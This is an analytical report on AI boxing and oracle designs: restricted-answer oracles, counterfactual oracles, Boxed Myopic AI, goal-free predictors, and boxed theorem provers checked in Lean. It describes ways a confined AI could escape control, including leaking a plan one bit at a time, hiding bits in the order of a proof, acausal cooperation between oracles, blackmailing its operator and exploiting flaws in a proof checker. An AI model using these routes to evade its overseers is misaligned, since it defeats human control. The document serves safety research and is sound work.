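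Wei Dai also entered "Bug Finder", in which the oracle names a place in a program and a type of error, and "Evacuation!", in which it names neighbourhoods to clear before a natural disaster. In all of these the oracle directs people's attention and the people do the work. That is a wider range of uses than "yes or no" suggests, and the approach suits any problem where the answer is hard to find but easy to recognise.

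The failed entries show the limits of this approach. Some entrants asked what the first self-replicating molecule was, or whether humans could trust the oracle, and Armstrong replied that they had to specify the permitted answers and how anyone would check them. Another entrant wanted the oracle to name up to seven ingredients for a new material, with percentages, and to receive a larger reward the more the patent sold for at auction. The material could be dangerous even if every ingredient on the list were harmless, and a commenter pointed out that the oracle would do best by inventing something obviously dangerous, so that governments would bid to keep it from each other.

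Subjective scoring has a weakness too. An entrant who wanted the oracle to pick out the passage of a safety proposal most worth studying admitted that the oracle would optimize for apparent insight, which may differ from actual insight. Armstrong agreed that this would remain a problem until people could measure actual insight.

"Bug Finder" is also dangerous whatever the oracle's motives, because attackers can use a list of flaws as easily as defenders can. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this for a class of two-player games in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If an AI's public advice always enables the defender to work out her best strategy, then an attacker who computes at least as well as she does, and who can solve systems of linear equations, can work out his best strategy too. The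 theorem doesn't apply if the AI advises only the defender, as in a box with one authorised reader, for as long as that reader keeps the answers secret.

### Steering by yes and no

When every item on a list is harmless, even a probably hostile oracle can be worth consulting. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) imagine N doors with a prize behind one of them. A player who may open only one door should follow the oracle whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. By the same rule, a researcher who can test only one of 32 harmless compounds, exactly one of which works, should follow an oracle that has a 4% chance of being friendly.

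In chess, their main example, a short list of permitted answers offers less protection. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so naming one takes 5 bits, and any single move is an ordinary thing to recommend. But a hostile adviser could keep the player's trust while recommending moves that look good and prove to be mistakes several moves later. Armstrong and his three co-authors on the paper judged the oracle approach "only moderately promising" and likely to work for a short period at best.

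Critics make the same objection to an oracle that can only say yes or no. Any plan that people could carry out can be written as a finite string of ones and zeros. The oracle could answer correctly until people trust it, then slip the plan into its later answers. The crudest version needs a cooperative human to ask "is the first bit 1?", then "is the second bit 1?", and so on until the whole text is out. The keepers can refuse to ask such questions. It is harder to guard against an oracle that biases one real decision after another, such as which project to fund or which official to believe, without spelling out a plan. Armstrong had conceded in the companion paper that narrow outputs would not prevent an oracle from pushing human development in a particular direction.

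The reply is that an oracle with episodic reward has no reason to manipulate people for the sake of later rewards. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 now and leaves the oracle to earn 0.5 on each of the next three questions, while a manipulative answer earns nothing now but makes those questions so easy that each earns 1. An oracle that adds up all its rewards will manipulate, because that earns 3 rather than 2.5, but one that counts only the current question will answer honestly, because that earns 1 rather than 0. *MONA* (2025) describes a way to train systems on this principle, in which each action earns credit only for its immediate reward and not for what it makes possible later. Foresight comes from an overseer's approval, and the method avoids feedback from real-world results. The reward of a low-bandwidth oracle that recommends research projects does depend on such results, so that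 oracle has a motive to influence whatever happens before the judges decide.

A commenter on *Contest* showed how that could go wrong within a single episode. Suppose a hostile AI is about to take over, and one option on the oracle's list would stop it. The oracle will recommend a different option if it expects the victorious AI to give it the maximum reward. A longer episode leaves more time for this to happen.

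Training may also fail to produce an oracle that cares only about the current episode. In the contest's comments, Paul Christiano objected that a system won't necessarily avoid manipulation just because manipulation gains it nothing, and he wanted arguments about which systems training would select. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, noted there that the standard training method does not distinguish between a system that cares about one episode and one that cares about many, because both get the same score if they give the same answers in training. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, thought that concern for the current question alone was quite likely necessary for a safe oracle and might well arise by default, but they knew of no way to guarantee it or test for it.

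Armstrong later warned in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that oracles that reason alike might cooperate without exchanging messages. Each would conclude that if it contributed a fragment of a design for a hostile AI, the others would do the same, and that the finished AI would reward them all. He wrote that a method he had devised against such bargains doesn't work here, because the future AI could probably see what each oracle had done. Whether oracles would try this, he added, depends on how they make decisions, what they stand to gain and what precautions people take. The plan also needs someone to collect the fragments and build the AI, so it is a remote danger for a laboratory that uses one oracle to choose between compounds.

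Finishing each episode before the next one starts would help with most of these worries. Rubi and Johannes considered cooperation across questions especially likely when an oracle expects more questions before the current one is settled. But it takes a year to judge a research project, so a laboratory that waits for each result gets one recommendation a year, or about 20 bits if it is choosing from a million projects. It could get a hundred times as much advice by asking a hundred questions at once, but the episodes would overlap, and the argument that the oracle has nothing to gain from steering would be much weaker.

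## The case for removing the AI's reason to influence its readers

Some designs limit what a hostile AI can send by restricting it to a short list of permitted answers. Others let the AI write at length but are set up so that it gains nothing from what people do after reading, and so has no reason to try to persuade them.

The simplest way to remove the AI's reason to influence its readers is to switch it off for good before anyone reads what it wrote. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that this is safe but useless, because the AI then has no incentive to answer well.

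### The counterfactual oracle

Their remedy, the counterfactual oracle, earns its reward only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. In the tuberculosis laboratory it might work like this:

1. The chemists ask about a quantity F that a later event will settle, such as how many of the 100 patients in a planned trial will recover. The oracle prints a forecast, o, which stays sealed.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, E, takes place. The chance is small, say one in a hundred.
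3. If there is no erasure, the keepers shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, no person ever reads the forecast. A machine stores it, waits for the trial to finish, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the rule for scoring the forecast. A message that talked its readers into releasing the oracle would earn 0 if they read it, and a poor score if only the machine did.

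S has to be a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true expected value. The most familiar is squared error, S = −(F − o)². Suppose the oracle gives the drug a 75% chance of working, in which case 80 patients will recover, and a 25% chance of failing, in which case 40 will. The expected number of recoveries is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70.

| Forecast | Calculation | Average score |
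|---|---|---|
| 70 | −(0.75 × 10² + 0.25 × 30²) | −300 |
| 80 | −(0.75 × 0² + 0.25 × 40²) | −400 |
| 40 | −(0.75 × 40² + 0.25 × 0²) | −1,200 |

The forecast of 70 has the highest average score even though exactly 70 recoveries will never happen. In general, if m is the expected value of F, the average score is −Var(F) − (m − o)². The oracle cannot change the first term, the variance of F, and the second is zero only when o = m.

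The factor I_E changes which expected value the oracle reports. The oracle's average reward is P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E], so only cases in which the answer is erased contribute to it. P(E) scales the reward for every forecast equally, so it doesn't affect which forecast is best. The best forecast is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread forecast cannot alter F, so the oracle cannot raise its score by making its prediction come true.

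The oracle must be unable to predict or influence the random draw. If it knew people would read its answer, it would earn 0 whatever it wrote and have no reason to tell the truth. If it could influence the draw, it would also have a motive to do so. Squared-error scores are never above zero, so it would prefer to avoid erasure. If the keepers added a large bonus to every score, it would prefer to cause erasure.

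Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to build other scoring rules from any smooth curve g that bends upwards, by setting S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). The average score is then the height, at m, of the curve's tangent at o. The tangent lies below the curve except where they touch, so the best choice is again o = m. If g also rises throughout, more likely outcomes earn higher average scores, so the keepers can ask for the most likely outcome together with its probability. With g(o) = o², naming an outcome with a 50% chance earns 0.25 on average, compared with 0.04 for one with a 20% chance.

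### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, to show what happens when a forecast affects its subject. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If investors and customers see it, they react, and the profit becomes 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not when its forecasts were published.

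The company would earn 6 if the oracle gave no forecast. A well-trained oracle forecasts 6, but when the keepers publish that figure, the company earns 7.8. Correcting the forecast to 7.8 doesn't help, because publishing the new figure changes the profit again.

| Published forecast | Calculation | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 8.88 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 8.88 | 9.53 |
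| 10.5 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 | 10.5 |

A published forecast x comes true only if x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore forecast 10.5, which would raise the profit 75% above what it would otherwise have been. The counterfactual oracle has no such incentive to influence profits, but its published forecasts are less accurate. Every company in the experiment earns 30% more than a perfectly trained oracle forecasts. The root-mean-square error is about 4.4, compared with an average profit of 12.5 without any forecast.

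An investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn therefore learns what it would earn if nobody read the forecast. In the experiment, anyone could correct for this because the reaction follows a known formula, but real investors have no such formula. The counterfactual answer is better for some purposes, such as when a health ministry is deciding whether to issue an influenza warning and needs to know how many people would fall ill without it. For much of science the two answers are the same, because whether a compound kills bacteria in a dish, for example, doesn't depend on who has read the forecast.

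### What the keepers have to give up

The keepers lose the answer whenever an erasure occurs, and they can't put the question to a second oracle. If the first oracle predicts that they will, it will forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. For the company above, the second oracle would forecast 6, people would read that, and the company would earn 7.8. The first oracle would therefore forecast close to 7.8, and people would read that forecast whenever there was no erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule is that a question must stay unanswered if its answer is erased.

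An erased question also needs an outcome. As they note, asking whether a treatment will work elicits useful information only if people test the treatment after an erasure. The keepers can reduce the testing by asking any number of questions under one draw and adding up the scores. Suppose the laboratory has 100 batches of 1,000 compounds and asks the oracle what percentage of the bacteria each compound will kill. On average, it loses one batch to erasure and has to test all 1,000 compounds. For each of the other 99, it reads the forecasts and tests only the ten most promising compounds. That comes to 1,000 + 990 = 1,990 tests instead of 100,000. Each batch of forecasts can carry over 6,000 bits, far more than a low-bandwidth oracle could send.

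Readers get an answer at once, but the oracle can't be scored until the outcome is known. If the question is whether a drug will damage the liver within ten years, the first score arrives after ten years. Scores are also scarce because only erased answers receive them. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 500 scores takes about 50,000 questions, although developers could erase more often during training.

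The scoring machine is another weakness. It is the only reader of the answers that affect the oracle's reward, so any motive the oracle has to manipulate a reader is directed at this machine. The oracle would find little to attack in a program that compares a number with a measurement, but much more in a language model that grades essays.

These conditions limit what the oracle can do. It can rank large numbers of compounds that the chemists already have, but it can hardly design a new one. To score a design, someone would have to make the molecule after the answer was erased, and the erased answer would then affect the world. The oracle's answers can be long, but they are mostly lists of forecasts.

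### An operator locked in with the machine

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a design that allows ordinary conversation. They call it Boxed Myopic AI because the AI is confined and plans only to the end of the current episode. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. The two exchange text, and the operator gives the AI a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0.

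The AI chooses its messages to maximise the reward for the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has all the reward it will get. A plan to take over the world, or even to get the operator to send an email afterwards, would therefore earn it no extra reward. In an ordinary arrangement, a sufficiently capable system that maximises reward would do best by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward. Cohen and colleagues include the operator because some tasks, such as judging an argument, need a person to score them, and they do not rely on the operator to prevent such a seizure.

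They point out a gap in this reasoning themselves. The reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, which can change. The AI might suspect that its real reward is whatever number the memory finally holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, all the AI's experience fits this theory as well as it fits the correct one.

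The proposed solution is to make the AI favour theories that need little working memory. Each theory is a program that predicts the operator's messages and rewards. The program may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = ½, ten extra cells make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the start. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take extra cells. If only events in the room affect the reward, the program can wait to model the outside world until the door opens and the episode ends, when its memory is unlimited.

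Cohen and colleagues call a theory benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the AI's own messages cause. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the AI always plans with a benign theory. The proof and the description of the room rest on these assumptions:

- The AI's theories include a true description of the world, with a starting probability above zero.
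- Every sufficiently accurate theory that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one.
- No information leaves the room while the door is shut, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes the design, in their words, "wildly intractable", because the AI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. They offer the design as a theoretical model that later, practical systems might copy.

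The assumption about memory is the most open to doubt. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. When two numbers described the state of the simulation, the network's widest layer had 20 neurons. In two tasks with states described by 24 numbers, the widest layers had 400 and 1,600 neurons. Larger environments seem to need larger networks, though Cohen and colleagues present this only as preliminary evidence. It supports the assumption weakly, because the proof needs the assumption to hold for every accurate theory and an average trend allows exceptions. A single compact theory that was accurate but not benign would break the argument.

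The theorem also gives no date by which the AI becomes safe. For the period before it does, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI will learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

### What Boxed Myopic AI could do

In some episodes a second person, the mentor, takes over the AI's side of the conversation, more often when the AI expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the mentor taking over falls towards zero, and that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect the AI to do far better than the mentor. They suggest that if the operator supplied enough data about cancer, the AI could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about the subject.

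Safety and usefulness conflict even in the mathematics. The upper bound on the mentor's involvement is inversely proportional to the starting probability of the true theory. A harsher penalty on memory can lower that probability along with those of the dangerous theories, so the bound allows a much longer period of mentoring.

A greater practical difficulty is that the operator must decide the reward before leaving the room. In the tuberculosis laboratory, the AI could propose and explain a new molecule, but nobody could test it until the episode was over, so the AI would earn its reward for a proposal that looked good on paper. Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover the fault later, start a new episode better informed,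 and ask for the best argument against the next proposal.

A drug that convinces the operator can still cause severe liver damage, so "not dangerous" is too generous. But the AI would have no reason to prefer a harmful molecule. It would overlook flaws that the operator couldn't see, but it wouldn't seek out the most harmful ones. Drug trials are better at catching accidents than sabotage, so they are far more trustworthy when the AI has no motive for sabotage. This is the best answer so far to Yudkowsky's argument about outputs that nobody can check, although it works only if the AI cares about nothing beyond the episode.

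The AI might also try to blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the box unless it received a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

Cohen and colleagues suggested two variants in 2021 that should favour correct answers over convincing ones. In the first, two AIs share the room and argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question. The operator decides who wins, and both lose if the door opens early. In the second, the AI writes a text for the operator, who reads it and then states a probability for some future event. The AI's score is the logarithm of the probability that the operator gave to what actually happened. If the text moves the operator from 50% to 90% and the event occurs, the score improves from −0.69 to −0.11. If the event doesn't occur, the score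 drops to −2.30, a heavy penalty for misleading the operator. The AI is also designed to forecast events as though its own messages had no effect on them, so that it has no incentive to rig the result.

### A predictor without goals

Boxed Myopic AI and the counterfactual oracle both pursue reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system designed to pursue no goal. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain existing data and gives each a probability, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. Training adjusts the system towards the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for anything that happens in the world. The system keeps no memory between questions.

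Scientist AI is meant to distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". Language models learn by predicting what people write, and Bengio and colleagues fear that the models also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would treat a written claim as something to explain. The writer may have made the claim because it is true, or because they wanted to deceive.

They argue that such a system could do much of research without being an agent. To choose an experiment, it works out how much each possible result would reduce the uncertainty between competing theories. If two theories of how a drug kills tuberculosis are equally likely, an experiment yields no information when both predict the same result and 1 bit when they predict opposite results. People then carry out the experiment and add the result to the data.

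The predictor could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that an action they propose will do harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The paper treats the predictor as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

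Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, acting on the answer, and reporting the result. They would rely on guardrails, security around the system and the law to prevent this. The predictor's lack of goals therefore protects people from the system itself but does little to stop users from causing harm with it.

### How training might avoid creating a goal

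*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a condition called consequence-invariant training. Training may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The rule also covers how developers choose which version to keep. Suppose they released two versions for a month and kept the one whose published forecasts proved more accurate. For the company that would have earned 6, the version that forecast 10.5 would beat the version that forecast 6, and the developers would have selected for influence without meaning to.

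Older oracle designs confine a system that may already have goals. Bengio and colleagues want to carry out the training itself inside the box, so that goals are unlikely to form. They support this with a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

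Those numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured R or C. R might be small because a catastrophe would require many wrong answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 30 separate questions to receive the answer "safe", and each was as likely to receive "unsafe", about one predictor in a billion would let it through. But errors often share a cause. A single misunderstanding of how a disease spreads could make all 30 answers wrong, and a far larger share of predictors would then let the plan through. C might be small because training contains no signal pointing towards danger. That is plausible, but goal-directed reasoning might still be a good way to become an accurate predictor.

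The bound covers danger from hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, questions written to fool the system, agents that developers build on top of it, or the interaction of several predictors. Bengio and colleagues also state what a method for sorting the training data into facts and claims would have to achieve, but they do not provide a finished one.

### Forecasts that still change the world

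A predictor without goals still influences anyone who acts on its predictions. Bengio and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2025, using the example of an election forecast that affects the vote. They added that several forecasts might each come true if published, so even a pure predictor would help determine the outcome by selecting which one to give.

Their first answer uses an idea from the counterfactual oracle. Users can ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's output has no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately. A second copy of the system then assesses whether releasing the answer would do harm. No questions are lost, and nobody has to wait for a score. But the deletion is imaginary, so nobody can check the answer against an outcome. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the output is sometimes really erased, and a machine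 can then compare the forecast with what happened. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the assumption has a probability of zero if it contradicts the system's information. The calculation then divides zero by zero, and any answer fits.

The 2026 design can instead take the effect into account. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an action whose results the predictor can estimate. The ordinary software around the predictor then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

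q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where the right-hand side is the probability that the predictor gives to event y, in circumstances x, if people see the forecast q. The same rule applied to the company's profit gives 10.5, where the counterfactual oracle gives 6. The user gets a forecast that comes true, and the forecast moves the profit.

Some questions have more than one forecast that would be correct once published. Suppose customers will leave their money in a bank if the published chance of its failure is below 50%, and withdraw it otherwise. The real chance of failure is 5% if they leave their money and 90% if they withdraw it. Publishing either 5% or 90% would therefore be correct, and the choice between them may decide whether the bank survives.

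For other questions, no forecast stays accurate once it is published. For example, a forecast of 50% or more that a beach will be crowded might keep people away, making the real chance 10%, while any lower forecast might attract them, making it 90%. The best forecast is then 50%, which is off by 40 percentage points.

Bengio and colleagues propose that the surrounding software choose between consistent forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit, and pick the least inconsistent forecast when none is consistent. This keeps any hidden goal in the predictor from influencing the choice. But whoever writes the rules would be deciding what happens to the bank.

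## The case that outputs should be ones anyone can check

Every design described so far relies on something that people may be unable to confirm. A short list of permitted answers is safe only if every item on it is harmless, and an AI trained to have no reason to persuade its readers is safe only if the training worked. Another approach is to accept only answers that anyone can check. Anyone with a pencil can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97, whether or not the person who said so is honest. A laboratory that accepted only such answers could use an AI it did not trust at all.

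Formal proofs are the best example of outputs anyone can check. Even Yudkowsky's side, which argues that people can't check a useful plan, makes an exception for them. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a small, trusted program verifies each step. Most proposals of this kind therefore put a theorem prover in the box.

### A theorem prover in a box

In the strictest version, the keepers write a theorem in a formal language and give it to the confined AI. The AI sends its proof to a checker inside the box. The checker sends out a 1 if the proof is correct and a 0 if it isn't, and the keepers then destroy the machine and the proof with it.

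A 1 means that the theorem follows from the axioms, whoever wrote the proof. A 0 means very little, because the theorem may be false or too hard to prove, or the AI may have withheld the proof. The AI still controls one bit, as a yes-or-no oracle does, but it can't make a false theorem look true. If the keepers submit both a statement and its negation, a hostile AI can only give the right answer or stay silent.

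Sarma and Hay noted in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) that researchers already used "oracle" in two ways. Besides the sense used so far in this report, it could mean a module that other programs query about one subject. A boxed theorem prover is an oracle in both senses.

The keepers could also ask for a design that meets an exact specification, together with a proof that it does. If a thousand designs qualify, the AI chooses among them, and it might choose one with a flaw that the specification doesn't rule out. The keepers can take this choice away by asking for the first qualifying design in alphabetical order. Only one answer is then correct, and if it has a flaw, the AI didn't put it there. But the AI must also prove that no earlier design qualifies, and that proof may be impossibly long. A checker that asks random follow-up questions can verify some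 such claims without reading a full proof, although answering them may take the AI an enormous amount of computation.

If people read the proof, it becomes a channel too. A proof with 20 intermediate results that can come in any order has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements, so the AI could hide 61 bits in the order alone, and more in its choice of names. Destroying the proof unread closes this channel, but then the keepers never learn why the theorem is true.

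### How a proof checker works

Lean, the checker used for the best-known results of 2026, is a programming language in which people can also write proofs. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Its core program, the kernel, checks that the object has the right type, much as other programming languages check that a program doesn't add a number to a word.

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is an example of an output anyone can check. S(n) means the number after n, so 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), and so on. Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m).

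1. 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1), because 2 is S(1).
2. 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1), by the second rule.
3. S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)), because 1 is S(0), and by the second rule again.
4. S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), by the first rule.
5. S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4, by the definitions of 3 and 4.

The checker only has to compare the symbols on each line with a rule. It needs no insight into numbers and no information about the author.

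Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the author has to choose the right rule at each step. If a proof has 20 steps and there are 10 possible moves at each, a blind search may have to try 10²⁰ sequences, while the checker follows only one. Good mathematicians and good AI systems search far more cleverly, but the gap remains large.

A 2026 result shows how short a valuable answer can be. The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, held that every polynomial formula of a certain kind is reversible. In July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Fable 5 found one that is not. A computer can confirm the counterexample by calculating one determinant and checking that the formula sends two different points to the same place. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* gives its length as 216 characters, or about 1,700 bits. According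 to Fortune (2026), other people had verified it by the next morning.

### What people still have to trust

People who rely on a checked proof still have to trust the checker. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a few lines of nonsense that the proof checker Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. The false proof relied on a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If the piece lay at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits combined the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved.

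The trick relied on an optional shortcut that lets a proof depend on compiled code, not on a fault in the kernel. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one beside the three standard ones. Lean's developers finished fixing the problem within five days. But Trail of Bits came across the flaw while experimenting with code review using an AI model, GPT-5.6, and a hostile prover could hunt for other flaws. The keepers can reject proofs that use extra axioms and run several checkers written by different people, so that the AI would have to get past all of them. They should also isolate the checking machine, since it has to open a file from an untrusted author.

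The statement is harder to get right. Suppose a hospital wants a dosing program and a proof that no patient ever exceeds the daily limit. Let L be the limit, g the amount the patient has already had, and d the new dose, all in whole milligrams. An engineer decides that the allowance left after the dose must never fall below zero, and writes

L − (g + d) ≥ 0.

In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. For a patient who has had 80 mg out of a limit of 100, the statement works out like this:

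| New dose | L − (g + d) in ordinary arithmetic | L − (g + d) in Lean's natural numbers | Is the engineer's statement true in Lean? | Is the dose within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 mg | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 500 mg | −480 | 0 | Yes | No |

The statement is true of every dosing program, including one that gives everybody 500 mg, so its one-line proof is correct but useless for telling a good program from a bad one.

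The engineer can fix the statement by writing g + d ≤ L instead. A program that never gives any medicine will then pass, as long as no patient starts the day over the limit. To exclude that program, the hospital must also require that each patient gets enough medicine, so it has to know how much is enough. A careful reader can find the subtraction mistake in the written statement, but nothing in the statement shows that a requirement is missing.

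An untrusted AI should not write the statement it is going to prove. When Anthropic had a team of AI agents translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a comparison program confirmed that their statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. By Anthropic's count, the finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. To trust the result, someone has to read the statement, which fits on one line, and the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

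### What AI systems proved in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers this by showing that, under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. The output was a written proof and a Lean version, which another model took a further 17 hours to write and verify. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

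The exact wording of the statement mattered here too. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI's agents proved the two called C and D, which allow an outside force. The proof, though correct, did not settle whether a fluid can break down without one, so it would not answer a reader who cared about that question.

In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that PSI's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run.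 PSI published a paper and Lean files, and two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four main theorems. However, one theorem in the paper relies on a result by other researchers that nobody had put into Lean, and a person has to confirm that the Lean statement is the conjecture.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through the argument. The keepers of a box that destroys its proofs would have only the first of these reasons.

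Anthropic's result of 2 December concerns the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place. Similarly, any linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. The problem is whether this also holds in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum physics. Anthropic's model Claude constructed a transformation for which it doesn't. The paper is five pages long, and CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* reports that the Lean version has 3,640 lines.

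Lean and two outside checkers accepted the main theorems, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine has compared the Lean statement with the paper's, and lists the known differences there. For example, the paper obtains the transformation as a stricter kind of limit than the Lean version does. That difference doesn't affect the invariant subspace problem, which is only about whether such a transformation exists.

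People had got this problem wrong before. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of the opposite answer, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo posted another proof of the opposite answer in 2023. Claude's paper does not identify Enflo's mistake, as CafeF points out, but the paper's proof has been checked, so Enflo's must contain a mistake even if nobody has found it yet.

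### What the results imply for boxes

None of these systems was a sealed oracle. The table shows what each had available, based on the accounts above and Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*.

| Result | Outside information | Guidance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | A stored copy of the internet | Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, supplied the system's own solution to a related problem, and passed ideas between groups |
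| Aaronson–Ambainis | The proof builds on published work by Lovett, Zhang and Reimer; the accounts do not mention internet access | David Turturean of PSI built the system, set the problem and checked the results |
| Invariant subspace | Claude read an OpenAI construction for a weaker problem nine days before the proof; the accounts do not mention live internet access | Researchers confirmed the argument and helped to improve the writing |

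The Navier–Stokes agents read stored pages and worked under monitoring and isolation, and keepers could reproduce these conditions inside a box. But the mathematical literature helped the agents a great deal. Scientific American credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with an approach that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster then pursued on a simpler version of the equations. In El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Antieau says that OpenAI's system followed in the steps of people who had spent years on such methods.

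Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that vague rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work also led OpenAI to try the Millennium problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. A system with older training data and no access to a library or rumours might have found nothing.

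In all three cases people had stated the question years earlier, so a checker could have reduced the final answer to a single bit, which would fit through a very narrow channel. Guiding the work along the way required a wider one. OpenAI's staff moved agents onto Navier–Stokes after seeing them solve the simpler problem, and used a coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group. Keepers who see only a 0 or a 1 can't guide the work this way, though a program inside the box might do some of it for them.

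The results are good evidence that a checkable answer can be worth having even if nobody trusts the system that produced it. We can learn little about containment from them, though, because nobody asked these systems to fool a checker or escape.

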